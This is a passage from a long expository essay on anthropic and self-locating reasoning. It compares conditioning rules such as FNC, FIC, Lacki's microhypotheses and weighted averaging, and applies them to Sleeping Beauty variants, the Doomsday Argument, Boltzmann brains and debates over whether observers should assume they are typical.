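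He is also troubled by a case about density. Suppose you use Newton's theory of gravity to calculate that the galaxy has a thousand Earth-like planets, then redo the calculation with Einstein's theory and get a billion. You haven't checked your work, so you consider the two figures equally likely. FNC makes you a million times more confident in the billion than in the thousand. Neal answers that intelligent species can interfere with each other. If they were very common, one of them would probably have colonised the Earth or made itself known, and nobody would have your memories of an apparently empty sky. In his simple model, a person with your memories is most likely to exist if the expected number of interfering species is about one. FNC therefore stops favouring more life beyond a certain point, and any single calculation about planets gets a much smaller boost.

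### When someone like you is certain to exist

FNC can handle freak observations in a universe that is merely very large. Some laboratory will measure 3.1 K by mistake, but someone with all your memories is much more likely to have a correct reading than a mistaken one. This works as long as nobody else is likely to have your exact memories. Neal roughly estimates that a human brain has at least 10 to the power of 30 billion possible sets of memories. He estimates that only about 10⁴² observers would ever have lived in the observable universe, even if every star had an inhabited planet.

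But the approximation nε fails in an infinite universe. Someone with exactly your memories exists with probability 1 on every theory that allows it, so conditioning on that person's existence doesn't favour any of these theories over another. FNC then gives no reason to prefer 2.7 K to 3.1 K, which was Bostrom's original complaint about non-indexical evidence. Neal accepts this and recommends ignoring infinity for now, because he doubts that the difference between a vast but finite universe and an infinite one can matter to questions about our own neighbourhood. He may be right, but ignoring infinity leaves the problem unsolved, and by his own account most current cosmological theories favour an infinite universe.

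### Adding a selection step

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, proposed a rule that puts the first person back in. (This Lewis is the astronomer Geraint Lewis, not the philosopher David Lewis.) They call it Full Indexical Conditioning (FIC). For a reasoner named Alice, the likelihood of a theory is

P(Alice exists) × P(a random draw from the observers picks Alice | Alice exists)

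The first factor is Neal's, and the second is 1/N, where N is the number of observers in Alice's reference class. Nobody has to actually make the draw. Brewer and colleagues describe a professor who writes a program to analyse its user's memories but cannot predict which of the N observers will use it.

The extra factor changes the Doomsday result. The probability that Alice exists is still the same for every total large enough to include her birth rank, but the draw now divides that probability by N, the number of humans who will ever live. FIC therefore keeps the 1/N penalty that Neal removed, and the probability of the future with 10¹⁴ people falls to about 0.001 again.

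One objection to this penalty is that it would lead some people to reason badly. If Alice learned that she was the last human alive, she would have to count this as evidence that few people had lived before her. Brewer and colleagues accept the inference. They say she would also have far better evidence about the past than we have about the future, and that any statistical method sometimes misleads people who get unusual data.

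FIC is more cautious than FNC about life elsewhere. Suppose Alice spreads her credence about how often life arises on a suitable planet evenly over many powers of ten. Under FNC, her existence makes her 99.9 per cent confident that life arises on more than one such planet in a thousand. Under FIC, a theory with twice as many observers makes Alice twice as likely to exist, but makes the draw half as likely to pick her if she does. These effects cancel, so her existence counts only against theories on which there would probably be no observers.

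FIC has the same difficulties as SSA because its second factor is a form of SSA. The reference class has to be at least as large as the population in question. If Alice counts only herself, the second factor becomes 1 and FIC reduces to FNC. Brewer and colleagues argue that any large enough class gives consistent answers, provided the unknowns are proportions and not population sizes. They also accept that being a conscious human is weak evidence that humans make up a large share of conscious beings, and that solipsism is the hypothesis with the highest likelihood. Lacki considers this a reason to reject SSA. Neal had considered a rule with the same name in 2006 and set it aside. He thought it required each observer to have a unique "essence" beyond their memories, and noted that it gives 1/2 for Sleeping Beauty.

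### Splitting theories into microhypotheses

Lacki also relies on physical detail, but includes it in the theories. He splits each broad theory, or macrotheory, into microhypotheses, each of which specifies exactly which observer sees what. An observation eliminates the microhypotheses that contradict it, and the credence in the macrotheory is the sum of the credences in its remaining microhypotheses.

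His main example is an urn that contains either one ball, numbered 1, or ten balls, numbered 1 to 10. You have credence 1/2 in each possibility. A hundred people at a cosmology conference, including you, each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. You draw ball 1. Learning only that somebody drew ball 1 would barely change your credences, because the probability of that happening in a hundred draws is 0.99997 even if the urn contains ten balls.

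The participants have names, however, so a microhypothesis can list the ball each of them draws. The one-ball theory has a single microhypothesis, in which everybody draws ball 1. The ten-ball theory has 10¹⁰⁰, all equally credible, and in 10⁹⁹ of them the person with your name draws ball 1. Ruling out the rest leaves the one-ball theory's credence at 1/2 and reduces the ten-ball theory's from 1/2 to 1/20. Rescaling gives 10/11 and 1/11. You would get the same answer if you had been the only person to draw, and you don't need to assume that you are a typical participant.

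The same counting works for the background radiation. Suppose the 3.1 K theory implies that exactly one of a million named astronomers gets a reading of 2.7 K, but doesn't specify which one. Then you get that reading in only a millionth of the theory's microhypotheses.

Lacki extends the method to theories that give only a probability. Suppose one theory implies that every habitable planet around a red dwarf star has life, and another puts the probability at 10⁻¹⁰⁰. We then find life on Proxima b, the nearest potentially habitable planet outside the solar system. Lacki treats the second theory as dividing red dwarfs into 10¹⁰⁰ types, only one of which supports life, but leaving open which one. The theory then has 10¹⁰⁰ implicit microhypotheses, one for each type. Only the one that picks out Proxima's type survives the discovery, so the first theory is almost certainly true.

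This version assumes that every duplicate of the Earth has the same kind of neighbour. In an infinite universe, some duplicates could have a Proxima b with life and others a Proxima b without it. Quantum measurements raise the same problem. If a gram of some material shows no decays in a century, we conclude that its half-life is longer than a nanosecond, even though some duplicates of us would see no decays by chance if the half-life were a nanosecond or less.

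Lacki solves this by numbering the duplicate Earths. Ours is Earth 1, the next closest is Earth 2, and so on. Each microhypothesis specifies what happens on every Earth, and we reject it unless our observation occurs on Earth 1. If it places our observation on Earth 492,155 instead, we can't keep it by deciding that we live there. The numbers are arbitrary, and shuffling them wouldn't change any conclusion.

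A critic could say that this reintroduces first-person evidence. "Earth 1 has a neighbour with life" is a statement about numbered planets, but we know it is true only because we numbered our own planet 1. Lacki replies that physicists often use arbitrary coordinates without treating them as facts about nature. He also limits the method to cases where the theory gives every numbered observer the same probability of each result.

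Without that limit, the Doomsday Argument would return. In SB-B, where the researchers carry out one run and you don't know whether it is Short or Long, you could give today the number 1. The Long theory would then split into two microhypotheses, one for each day that number 1 might be. Learning that it is Monday would eliminate one of them and favour Short. Lacki blocks this step because the Long theory does specify who observes Monday, namely whoever wakes that day. You just don't know which of the theory's days your number 1 refers to. The limit is reasonable, but it excludes some useful comparisons, such as those between evolved observers and freak brains, because theories give them different chances of seeing a stable world. Bostrom's cosmological problem therefore remains partly unsolved.

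### The naive rule and the sham coin

When observers at different locations would see different things, and you don't know which location is yours, a microhypothesis doesn't give your data a single likelihood. Lacki's first attempt at a rule, which he calls naive, uses the highest one:

P(μ | D) = P(μ) × maxᵢ P(D | μ, i) ÷ [the sum of P(μ′) × maxᵢ P(D | μ′, i) over all microhypotheses μ′]

Here μ is a microhypothesis, D is your data, and i runs over the locations you might occupy if μ is true. P(D | μ, i) is the probability that an observer at i gets D, and maxᵢ means the largest of these values. If μ determines what everyone sees, it remains possible as long as at least one person you might be sees D. In SB-B, learning that it is Monday is consistent with both Short and Long, so your credence in each stays at 1/2.

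Lacki then shows that an irrelevant detail can make the rule fail. SB-B′ is the same as SB-B, except that the researchers also promise to toss a fair coin each day and tell you the result. A friend on the team warns you that they are lying. They will either report Heads on Monday and, if they wake you again, Tails on Tuesday (Strategy A), or do the reverse (Strategy B). Neither you nor your friend knows which strategy they chose. This gives four microhypotheses, each with a prior credence of 1/4.

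| Microhypothesis | Monday's report | Tuesday's report | Credence after "Heads" | Credence after "Tails" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, Strategy A | Heads | none | 1/3 | 0 |
| Short, Strategy B | Tails | none | 0 | 1/3 |
| Long, Strategy A | Heads | Tails | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Long, Strategy B | Tails | Heads | 1/3 | 1/3 |

If the researchers report Heads, they eliminate one of the two Short microhypotheses. Both Long ones remain, because in each of them you hear Heads on one of the days. Your credence in Long therefore rises from 1/2 to 2/3, as it also does if they report Tails. You could have predicted this change before hearing the report, and the report has nothing to do with the length of the run.

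This is the indication effect. Any datum shifts credence towards the theory with more observers, and the shift grows with the number of observers. If a Long run lasted n days, with a different report on each day in an unknown order, any report would raise your credence in Long from 1/2 to n/(n + 1). With a trillion days, you would be as confident as the Presumptuous Philosopher. Neal's fly example works in much the same way, since a longer run gives any particular detail more chances to occur.

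### The same puzzle as an argument for 1/3

Titelbaum's 2008 paper contains a case with almost the same structure, called Technicolor Beauty, but he draws the opposite conclusion from it. The case adds a friend who rolls a fair die to the original Sleeping Beauty problem. If the roll is odd, the friend leaves a red paper in Beauty's room on Monday and a blue one on Tuesday. If it is even, the colours are reversed. Beauty knows the plan, and when she wakes she sees, say, a red paper.

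Like the sailor's child, Beauty can name her location without knowing its place in the order, because the paper lets her call today "the red-paper day". Her evidence is then the physical proposition that she is awake on the red-paper day. This was certain given tails but had probability 1/2 given heads, because the red-paper day might have been Tuesday, when she would have been asleep. Ordinary updating takes her credence in heads to 1/3, as it would have if the paper had been blue. Titelbaum then argues that the colours are irrelevant to the coin, so her credence should also be 1/3 in the original problem, without papers.

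Lacki and Titelbaum agree that the extra detail is irrelevant. Lacki starts from a credence of 1/2 before the report and concludes that a rule that moves it to 1/3 must be faulty. Titelbaum instead starts from a credence of 1/3 after the paper and concludes that Beauty should have been at 1/3 already. If she was, the paper doesn't change her credence, so there is no predictable shift.

What Beauty's credence in heads should be depends largely on how she got her evidence. Suppose an outsider asks the researchers, "Is she awake on the red-paper day?" and they say yes. They could have said no, and the outsider's credence in heads should fall to 1/3. A second outsider asks for the colour of the paper on one of the days when she is awake. If there are two such days, the researchers pick one at random. They answer "red", which had probability 1/2 whether the coin landed heads or tails, so this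 outsider's credence should stay at 1/2. Lacki draws a similar distinction between an outsider's questions when he discusses another variant.

Beauty is like the first outsider in what she can report, and like the second in that she was bound to see some colour. Halfers can therefore say that Titelbaum treats her evidence as if it could have counted against tails. But the second outsider's calculation relies on someone picking a day at random, and Lacki himself insists that nobody samples a day in SB-B. Titelbaum's reading has the advantage of using only ordinary updating on a physical proposition, but with many more wakings, the same reasoning would make Beauty nearly certain of a trillion-day run before she had learned anything else about it.

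The naive rule gives 1/2 before the report and 1/3 after it, so it fails on both readings. To keep the credence at 1/2 throughout, Lacki averages the likelihoods over locations instead of taking the highest one, weighting each location by how confident you are of being there.

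## What should set our credence about where we are?

An average over locations needs weights, so you have to decide how confident you are of being in each place. The obvious choice is to give equal weight to every place you might be. Cosmologists call this the assumption that we are typical, or the principle of mediocrity. Hartle and Srednicki argued in *Are We Typical?* (2007) that no observation supports the assumption, and physicists and philosophers still disagree about what could justify or replace it.

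### Humans and Jovians

Hartle and Srednicki use a parable to make their argument. According to theory A, intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere, while according to theory B, none do. Jupiter is much larger than the Earth, so if A is true, there are many more Jovians than humans. Hartle and Srednicki think it would be absurd to reject A merely because it makes humans unusual, without even looking at Jupiter.

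SSA leads to this conclusion if the reference class contains every intelligent being in the solar system. Suppose the two theories start equally credible, and that 99 per cent of these beings are Jovians if A is true. Being human then has probability 1/100 given A and 1 given B, so your credence in A should fall from 1/2 to 1/101.

Hartle and Srednicki call the mistake a "selection fallacy". The calculation treats us as if some physical process had picked us at random from a class, and we have no evidence of any such process. We also know of many classes in which humans are not typical, such as all compact objects with a mass between 10 and 100 kilograms. Their own rule uses only the fact that our data occur at least once in the universe. It is close to Neal's rule of conditioning on the existence of someone with exactly your memories, and has the same trouble with very large universes.

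In *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure*, Bousso, Freivogel and Yang (2007) objected that the rule would end experimental science. You couldn't reject any theory until you knew how many other laboratories there were. Building a second laboratory would make the first one's results less conclusive, because any result would have another chance to occur somewhere.

The physicist Don Page replied within three months in *Typicality Defended* (2007). He agrees that a theory can be correct even if it makes us atypical, because a high prior can outweigh a low likelihood. But he objects to how Hartle and Srednicki define likelihoods. Under his normalization principle, we should consider only theories whose likelihoods for all possible data sets add up to 1. In a universe with many observers who see red and many who see blue, "somebody sees red" and "somebody sees blue" each have a probability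 close to 1, so they add up to almost 2 rather than 1.

Page's principle rules out Hartle and Srednicki's likelihoods, but it doesn't show that we are typical. You could give one observer 90 per cent of the weight and divide the rest among the others, and your probabilities of seeing red and seeing blue would still add up to 1.

Other physicists kept the assumption of typicality and tried to avoid the parable's conclusion. Garriga and Vilenkin (2007), in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse*, pointed out that SIA, which they acknowledge is controversial, raises the prior of the theory with Jovians by the same factor that being human then lowers it. Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, describes a scheme that assumes typicality only among observers who share our data. We already know that we aren't Jovians, so their number makes no difference. But Bostrom had shown that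 with a reference class this narrow, our data can't distinguish between theories on which at least one such observer exists. A defender of typicality therefore needs a class that excludes Jovians but still lets a measurement count as evidence.

### Testing a theory together with an assumption about location

Srednicki and Hartle (2009), in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, conceded that their earlier rule cannot distinguish between theories of a very large universe. They base their new proposal on two kinds of probability. A third-person probability concerns the universe as a whole, such as the probability that it contains at least one red region. A first-person probability concerns what we will observe. A physical theory supplies only third-person probabilities, because even a complete description of the universe doesn't specify which copy of our data is ours.

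To get from one to the other, they add a xerographic distribution, which takes its name from photocopying. If our data occur at N locations, the distribution assigns each location A a probability ξ_A that we are the copy there, and these probabilities add up to 1. The first-person probability of a future observation q is then

P(we observe q | T, ξ) = the sum over all locations A of ξ_A × P(q occurs at A | T)

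Typicality is the special case in which every ξ_A equals 1/N. Srednicki and Hartle treat it as one assumption among many. They call a theory paired with a distribution a framework, and they test the pair together. They assign each framework a prior and update it with Bayes' theorem. The distribution can also cover a wider group than the copies of our data, such as all observers.

They illustrate this with a universe that goes through a series of cycles, each entirely red or entirely blue. The colours could stand for two temperatures of the background radiation. Suppose there are 100 cycles, and each has a probability of 1/2 of containing observers, who always see its colour correctly. Every cycle is red according to the All Red theory, but only ten are red according to the Some Red theory. Suppose also that you observe that your own cycle is red.

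If your evidence is only that somebody sees red, that evidence has probability almost exactly 1 given All Red and 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 0.999, given Some Red, so you learn almost nothing about which theory is true. If you assume that you are typical of all observers, the likelihood is the fraction of cycles that are red, multiplied by the probability that there are any observers. That is about 1 given All Red and 0.1 given Some Red, so if you start with equal credence in the two theories, your credence in All Red rises to 10/11. But if you assume that you are typical only of observers who see red, the likelihoods are again about 1 and 0.999.

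Now suppose you are unsure about the assumption as well as the theory, and give each of the four frameworks a prior of 1/4.

| Theory | You are typical of | Likelihood of your data | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Red | all observers | 1.000 | 0.323 |
| All Red | observers who see red | 1.000 | 0.323 |
| Some Red | all observers | 0.100 | 0.032 |
| Some Red | observers who see red | 0.999 | 0.322 |

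Your total credence in All Red is now 0.65, compared with 0.91 if you took for granted that you were typical of all observers. Most of the remaining credence in Some Red comes from the framework in the last row, which assumes from the start that you are one of the people who see red. Srednicki and Hartle acknowledge that such an assumption explains the data only trivially.

Srednicki and Hartle's more serious use of atypicality concerns Boltzmann brains, which are freak observers that arise from random fluctuations. In some cosmological theories, Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers. If such a theory is true and we are typical of everyone with our data, we are probably Boltzmann brains, and our next observations should be disordered. Srednicki and Hartle suggest keeping the theory but giving weight only to locations close to a Big Bang. The framework then predicts an orderly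 future, and orderly observations support it.

*Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology* (Azhar 2015) extends the model to regions with different probabilities of containing observers, and to distributions that cover only some of the regions. For any fixed theory, assuming we are typical of everyone with our data always gives the highest likelihood, or ties for it. This is no longer true when the theory can vary too. There might be three cycles, for example, each with a probability of 1/2 of containing observers. A theory with one red cycle, combined with typicality, gives our data a likelihood of 1/2. A theory with the first two cycles red, combined with the assumption that we are typical of observers in those two cycles, gives 3/4.

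Azhar concludes that we should look for the best framework and then infer from it how typical we are. The example supports this less than it seems to, because the theory with two red cycles also gives 3/4 if we assume that we are typical of everyone with our data. The theory's advantage therefore comes from its extra red cycle, not from atypicality.

The philosopher Simon Friederich has a different objection to xerographic distributions, which is that a distribution expressing our ignorance of our location survives our learning exactly where we are. Suppose there are two copies of you, and you divide your credence equally between a distribution that gives each location 1/2 and one that gives them 9/10 and 1/10. You then learn that you are at the first location. Bayes' theorem leaves you with credence 5/14 in the even distribution and 9/14 in the uneven one. You are no longer ignorant of your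 location, but you still have to divide your credence between two descriptions of that ignorance. Hypotheses about a coin's bias also survive a toss, but a bias is a physical property of the coin. It is hard to say what property of the world a xerographic distribution describes. (WFG avoids the problem because its weights are themselves credences about location, which change when you learn where you are.)

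Frank Arntzenius and Cian Dorr, in *Self-Locating Priors and Cosmological Measures* (2017), also treat the weights as credences. On their approach, a person has prior credences about which possible world is actual and about where they are within each world, and updates all of them on evidence about the here and now. Arntzenius and Dorr use this to make sense of how cosmologists reason about infinite universes. On this approach, we don't need to test a distribution as if it were a physical hypothesis, but we still have to decide which priors are reasonable.

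### Indifference among observers in the same state

In *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026) defend typicality against the view that Azhar supported in 2015. They reason about observer-instants, each of which is an observer at a particular time. An observer-instant's subjective state is everything the observer believes at that time about herself and her surroundings, true or not. Under their Principle of Self-Locating Indifference, she should make predictions as if she were chosen at random from all the observer-instants that share her subjective state, across all the possible universes that a theory allows.

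The right prediction can therefore differ from person to person. In an example from Garriga and Vilenkin, half of all civilizations are large and half are small, each has exactly one astronomer, and nobody knows the size of their own civilization. An astronomer should have credence 1/2 that they live in a large civilization. An ordinary citizen should have a higher credence, because most citizens live in large ones.

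The narrow class also causes less trouble here, because it consists of observers who share your state *before* a measurement. An astronomer about to read her instrument has the same beliefs as some observers who will get 2.7 K and others who will get 3.1 K. The probability of each reading is the fraction of these observers who go on to get it. Jovians aren't in the class, but the reading still counts as evidence. Data we already have are harder to handle. Azhar and colleagues suggest imagining ourselves before the discovery, which widens the class to everyone who shared our memories up to then. They admit it is hard to choose priors for that time without being influenced by what we know now.

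The rule for a single theory is

P(X | S) = [the sum of P(U) × n_X(U)] ÷ [the sum of P(U) × n(U)]

Here S is your subjective state, U runs over the theory's possible universes, and P(U) is the probability of U under the theory. The number of observer-instants in state S in universe U is n(U), and n_X(U) is the number of these for which proposition X is true.

Suppose a theory gives one universe a probability of 1/3 and another 2/3. The first contains one person in your state, who is about to have a heart attack. The second contains two people in your state, one of whom is about to have one. Your risk is (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1) ÷ (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2) = 3/5. Averaging the risks in the two universes without weighting them by the number of people in your state would give 2/3. The weighting also raises your credence that you live in the second universe from 2/3 to 4/5.

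### Why count every observer equally?

Azhar and colleagues admit that no observation could test whether we are typical. Their main argument is that assuming typicality maximizes the expected fraction of observers who reach correct conclusions. They borrow an illustration from Vilenkin that resembles Bostrom's dungeon. Everyone at a conference bets £100 on the colour of their own hat, which they can't see, and 80 per cent of the hats are white. If they all bet on white, 80 per cent win, compared with about half if they bet at random. After 20 such conferences, 99.7 per cent of people who always bet on white would be ahead.

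They then apply the idea to a measurement that many observers make in one universe, with a typical error of 1 per cent. One group assumes its readings are typical. The other assumes its readings will be 10 per cent too high on average, and corrects for this. The probability of getting within 2 per cent of the true value is 0.95 for a member of the first group and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ for a member of the second. Azhar and colleagues say this is the usual reason for preferring an unbiased measurement to a biased one.

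The argument works well when all the observers exist, as in SB-A, where both runs of the experiment take place. But it doesn't settle how to weigh universes with different numbers of observers. Suppose two possible universes are equally likely, one with a million people in your state and the other with one, and everyone bets on which universe is real. The average number of winners is 500,000 if they all bet on the larger universe and 1/2 if they all bet on the smaller one, but the average *fraction* of people who win is 1/2 either way. The argument supports weighting universes by their number of observers only if you pool the people from all possible universes before you take the fraction.

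For this step, Azhar and colleagues use a separate argument. Imagine numbering the observer-instants in your state in each universe. They make two assumptions:

1. If you knew which universe was real, you should consider yourself equally likely to have any of the numbers in it.
2. If you knew your number but not the universe, you should go by the theory's own probabilities for the universes that contain an observer with that number.

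Suppose you learn that you are number 1. Both universes have a number 1, so by the second assumption the two universes are now equally likely. By the first assumption, if you are in the larger universe, you are equally likely to have any number from 1 to a million. The larger universe is therefore a million times more likely before you learn your number.

This generalises Elga's argument about Sleeping Beauty, as they acknowledge. A follower of David Lewis would reject the second assumption, because on Lewis's view learning that you are number 1 favours the small universe, just as learning that it is Monday favours heads. The derivation shows what a thirder is committed to, but it won't persuade a halfer.

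### Within one theory or between theories?

Azhar and colleagues apply the weighting only among the possible universes of a single theory. The divisor in their formula ensures this by rescaling each theory's predictions separately. They reject SIA as a rule for comparing theories because of the Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment.

This makes your credences depend heavily on what counts as one theory. Suppose a theory implies that a chance event gave the universe a probability of 1/2 of being small, with one observer in your state, and 1/2 of being large, with a million. You should be a million times more confident that you live in the large universe. Now suppose instead that one theory requires the small universe and another requires the large one. If you give each theory a prior of 1/2, your credences stay at 1/2. The two cases have the same numbers of observers and the same initial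 probabilities, and differ only in whether the 1/2 describes a physical chance or your own ignorance.

The same difference separates two versions of Sleeping Beauty. With a fair coin, a single theory allows two histories, so Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3 when she wakes and 1/2 once she learns that it is Monday. In SB-B, no chance process decides the length of the one run that takes place, so Short and Long are rival theories. Credence in Short should be 1/2 on waking and 2/3 after learning that it is Monday. Azhar and colleagues don't discuss SB-B, but their rule implies Elga's answers for the coin and Lewis's for SB-B.

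Their reply to the Jovian parable also depends on this limit. They say that nobody learns anything new in the original parable, and that humans and Jovians don't share a subjective state. In their replacement parable, theory A implies that Earth has 100 million people without a certain gene and 100 billion people with it. Theory B implies that only the 100 million without it exist. The gene has no visible effect, but a new drug cures a rare disease in people with the gene and makes it worse in people without it. You take the drug and get worse. This had probability 1/1,001 if A is true and 1 if B is true. Even a doctor who was 99 per cent sure of A should now have a credence of only 0.09 in it.

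Azhar and colleagues consider this result clearly sensible. But a supporter of SIA would first multiply the odds on A by 1,001, which would exactly cancel the effect of your reaction to the drug. The new parable shows that typicality can lead to reasonable conclusions if you have already decided not to apply SIA between theories.

### Replies to the critics

Azhar and colleagues answer the charge of a selection fallacy with a thought experiment about clones. Scientists make five identical clones of a sleeping man and put them in rooms numbered in the order of their creation. They also use a random process to give each clone a second number from 1 to 5. Nobody has selected which clone "you" are, so it seems Hartle and Srednicki would not apply probabilities to the room number. Yet if the clones all bet on the same value for either number, one in five wins.

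Now suppose the scientists clone every clone again, 100 times in all, and each clone wins $10 for a correct guess and loses $1 for a wrong one. In the end, 99.77 per cent of the clones are ahead on their room numbers, and the same percentage on their random numbers. If the clones saw the two lists of past results without labels, they couldn't tell which was which.

Hartle and Srednicki's earlier rule of counting only what we know for certain conflicts with the standard answer to a simple problem. One urn contains two white balls and eight black ones, and another contains eight white and two black. You choose an urn at random and draw a white ball from it. By the standard answer, the probability that you chose the first urn is now 1/5. But all you know for certain about the urn is that it contained at least one white ball, which is true of both, so under the rule you would stay at 1/2.

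Azhar and colleagues argue against the later proposal. They say that if we can freely choose the xerographic distribution, we can make almost any theory fit the data. A theory that puts the background radiation at 2.7 K could "predict" 5 K if we assumed that we lived in one of the rare places where observers measure 5 K. Srednicki and Hartle could reply that such a contrived distribution deserves a tiny prior. That would reduce the problem, but they would then have to justify the tiny prior, and the obvious justification is that the distribution singles out a few observers for no good reason.

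Boltzmann brains also cause difficulties for indifference. If a theory implies that most observers in your state are Boltzmann brains, the principle makes you almost certain that you are one. Azhar and colleagues don't think evidence can refute such a theory, because a Boltzmann brain would have no reason to trust its memories or reasoning. They reject these theories as useless because we almost certainly couldn't do science if one were true. This is a practical reason to set a theory aside and gives us no reason to think it false.

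### Is indifference rationally required?

Elga gave a well-known philosophical argument for indifference in 2004. In his example, a man called Al and his exact duplicate go to sleep, someone tosses a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads, and both men wake. Let *a* be the credence that each should have in being Al.

1. Suppose one of them learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.
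2. Compare a case in which only one man wakes: Al if the coin lands heads, and the duplicate if it lands tails. Whoever wakes should have credence 0.1 in heads.
3. If the answer in the first case is also 0.1, then 0.1*a* ÷ [0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)] = 0.1. The only solution is *a* = 1/2.

In *Against Self-Location*, Emily Adlam denies that the two cases are alike. In the second, a physical process determines who wakes, whereas in the first both men wake and nothing determines which of them "you" are. She argues that no credence about such a purely self-locating question is rationally compelling, and that any weights are permissible as long as they obey the rules of probability. To block Elga's argument, she has to deny that you should always adopt your conditional credence once you learn the condition, a significant departure from ordinary Bayesian reasoning.

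Her first argument is about bets. Suppose scientists make five copies of you, number them 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and feed them in proportion to their numbers while they are in a coma for a year. On waking, each copy bets on its own number before it can find out how heavy it is. If the copies want as many of them as possible to win, they should all bet on 1, but if they care about each copy in proportion to its mass, they should all bet on 10. Adlam concludes that the weights merely record how much you care about each copy. Once you have decided whose winnings matter, there is nothing left to find out, whereas with an ordinary die you can decide what you want to achieve and still have to find out whether the die is fair. The same applies if the goal is true belief, because you have to decide whose true beliefs to count.

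Her second argument draws on Bertrand's paradox: indifference gives different answers depending on how you divide up the possibilities. Suppose you drop a needle on a floor whose boards are as wide as the needle is long. If every angle is equally likely, the needle crosses a crack with probability 2/π, or about 0.64. If instead every distance the needle can span across the boards is equally likely, the probability is 1/2. We can settle the matter by studying how people drop needles, because someone who drops them blindly will produce all angles equally often, while someone who aims at the cracks won't.

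The five copies raise the same problem. Your credence in being the heaviest is 1/5 if each person gets an equal share, but 10/18 if each kilogram does, assuming their masses end up in proportion to their numbers. Here there is no process to study, because nothing dropped you into one of the bodies. A defender of indifference could stipulate one share per observer. Adlam compares this to stipulating that every face of a die is equally likely, which would be a mistake if the die were weighted. Indifference is sensible when you have reasons that favour two possibilities equally, but she doesn't think it follows when there is no possible reason to favour either.

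Azhar and colleagues don't address this argument, and their replies to other critics answer only part of it. The example of the hats doesn't help them, because people at a conference have names, and a physical process determined who got which hat. The example of the clones is a better test. Whichever room you are in, the chance that your random number would be 3 was 1/5, so your credence that it is 3 should be 1/5 however you weight the rooms. But your credence that your *room* number is 3 is the weight you give to that room. They overlook this difference between random numbers and room numbers. Hiding the labels doesn't remove it, because being unable to tell the lists apart doesn't force you to weight the rooms equally.

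The results of the bets still give you a good reason for indifference if you want as many clones as possible to be right. Adlam accepts this, but asks why everyone has to share that goal. Her view has uncomfortable consequences too. If you know that exactly one of 1,000 people with your experiences is a simulation, she would allow you to be 99 per cent confident that you are that one. You could be certain that you weren't a simulation if none of the 1,000 were, so it seems that you should be nearly certain that you aren't when only one is. Adlam replies that you can be certain when there are no simulations because you know that experiences like yours are incompatible with being a simulation. Adding a single simulation makes that claim false, so she doesn't think the two cases are close.

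Her view would also weaken the evidence for theories of a very large universe. If observers in exactly your state will get every possible reading, your credence in getting a particular reading is purely self-locating. A theory could fit any reading if you chose suitable weights. Adlam accepts that such credences can't confirm physical theories. Azhar and colleagues would see this as a reason to adopt indifference, since science in a very large universe depends on it. That dependence gives scientists a strong practical reason to assume that they are typical, but it doesn't show that assuming otherwise is irrational.

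### Consequences for a weighted average

WFG, like any other scheme that averages over the locations you might occupy, needs starting weights for them. If indifference is correct, all observers in your state within a single universe get equal weight. But Azhar and colleagues haven't decided whether a state that lasts longer should count for more, and they set aside infinite universes, where the fractions depend on how you count.

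Indifference within each universe also doesn't settle the weights when theories disagree about which locations exist. In SB-B, if you give Short and Long a credence of 1/2 each and divide Long's half equally between its two days, your credence that it is Monday is 3/4. If you instead give all three possible wakings equal credence, as SIA recommends, it is 2/3.

Srednicki and Hartle treat the weights as an assumption that you should state openly and compare with alternatives. Arntzenius and Dorr think you should defend them in the same way as your other priors. If Adlam is right, you can choose any weights you like, and your credences in physical theories can depend on that choice. Suppose your evidence would justify a credence of 0.9 in a theory if you were at one location, and 0.3 if you were at another. Equal weights give an average of 0.6, but other weights give anything from 0.3 to 0.9.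 The choice of weights matters unless your evidence would justify the same credence at every location you might occupy.

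## How do credences about location weight credences about physics?

In WFG, you average over the locations you might occupy, such as a day, a room or a place in a queue, and weight each one according to what you know about your location. Lacki reached the final formula through two simpler averages, whose faults explain why it needs most of its parts.

### Averaging with equal shares

In SB-B′, the researchers tell you the result of a sham coin toss each day. Lacki's naive rule used the location where your data were most probable, so any report raised your credence in a Long run from 1/2 to 2/3. The obvious repair is to use the mean likelihood instead of the highest. If a microhypothesis μ contains n locations you might occupy, your credence in it after getting data D is then proportional to

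P(μ) × [the sum of P(D | μ, i) over those locations i] ÷ n

This combines SSA with fine-graining, because it treats you as a random occupant of the n locations. Each of the four microhypotheses in SB-B′ has a prior credence of 1/4. Monday's report is Heads under Strategy A and Tails under Strategy B. If you hear Heads, Short with Strategy A keeps its 1/4 and Short with Strategy B drops to 0. Each Long microhypothesis drops to 1/8, because you hear Heads on only one of its two days. Short and Long then total 1/4 each, so after normalizing, your credence in Short is still 1/2.

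A problem arises when you also learn that it is Monday. Heads on Monday means Strategy A, so only two microhypotheses remain, Short at 1/4 and Long at 1/8, and your credence in Short rises to 2/3. Lacki objects that the rule halved the Long microhypothesis only because you didn't know the day. Now you do know it, but the rule can't undo the halving. If you had learned the day first, you could have left Tuesday out of the average, and hearing Heads would then have kept Short at 1/2, so the result depends on the order in which you learn the two facts. You could avoid this by always averaging over both days, whatever you have learned since, but then Short ends at 2/3 in either order, which is the shift behind the Doomsday Argument.

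In the 2021 preprint, Lacki describes this as counting the evidence against Long twice, first because you don't know where you are and then because you find out. A defender of SSA would reply that you received two pieces of news and counted each once. If the run is Long, you had a 1/2 chance of hearing Heads, and then a 1/2 chance that the day was Monday. If the run is Short, the chance that the day was Monday was 1. Lacki's objection will persuade only people who already think that learning the day shouldn't count against Long.

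The equal average does remove one consequence of SSA that troubled Lacki, its support for solipsism. Suppose exactly one of two possible observers, A and B, exists if Small is true, and both exist if Large is true. Fine-graining splits Small into "only A exists" and "only B exists", with a credence of 1/4 each, while Large has a single microhypothesis with a credence of 1/2. If you discover that you are A, you eliminate "only B exists" and halve your credence in Large, so the two theories remain equally credible. The same reasoning doesn't block the Doomsday Argument, because no history contains a second human without a first, so Small has no counterpart of "only B exists" to eliminate.

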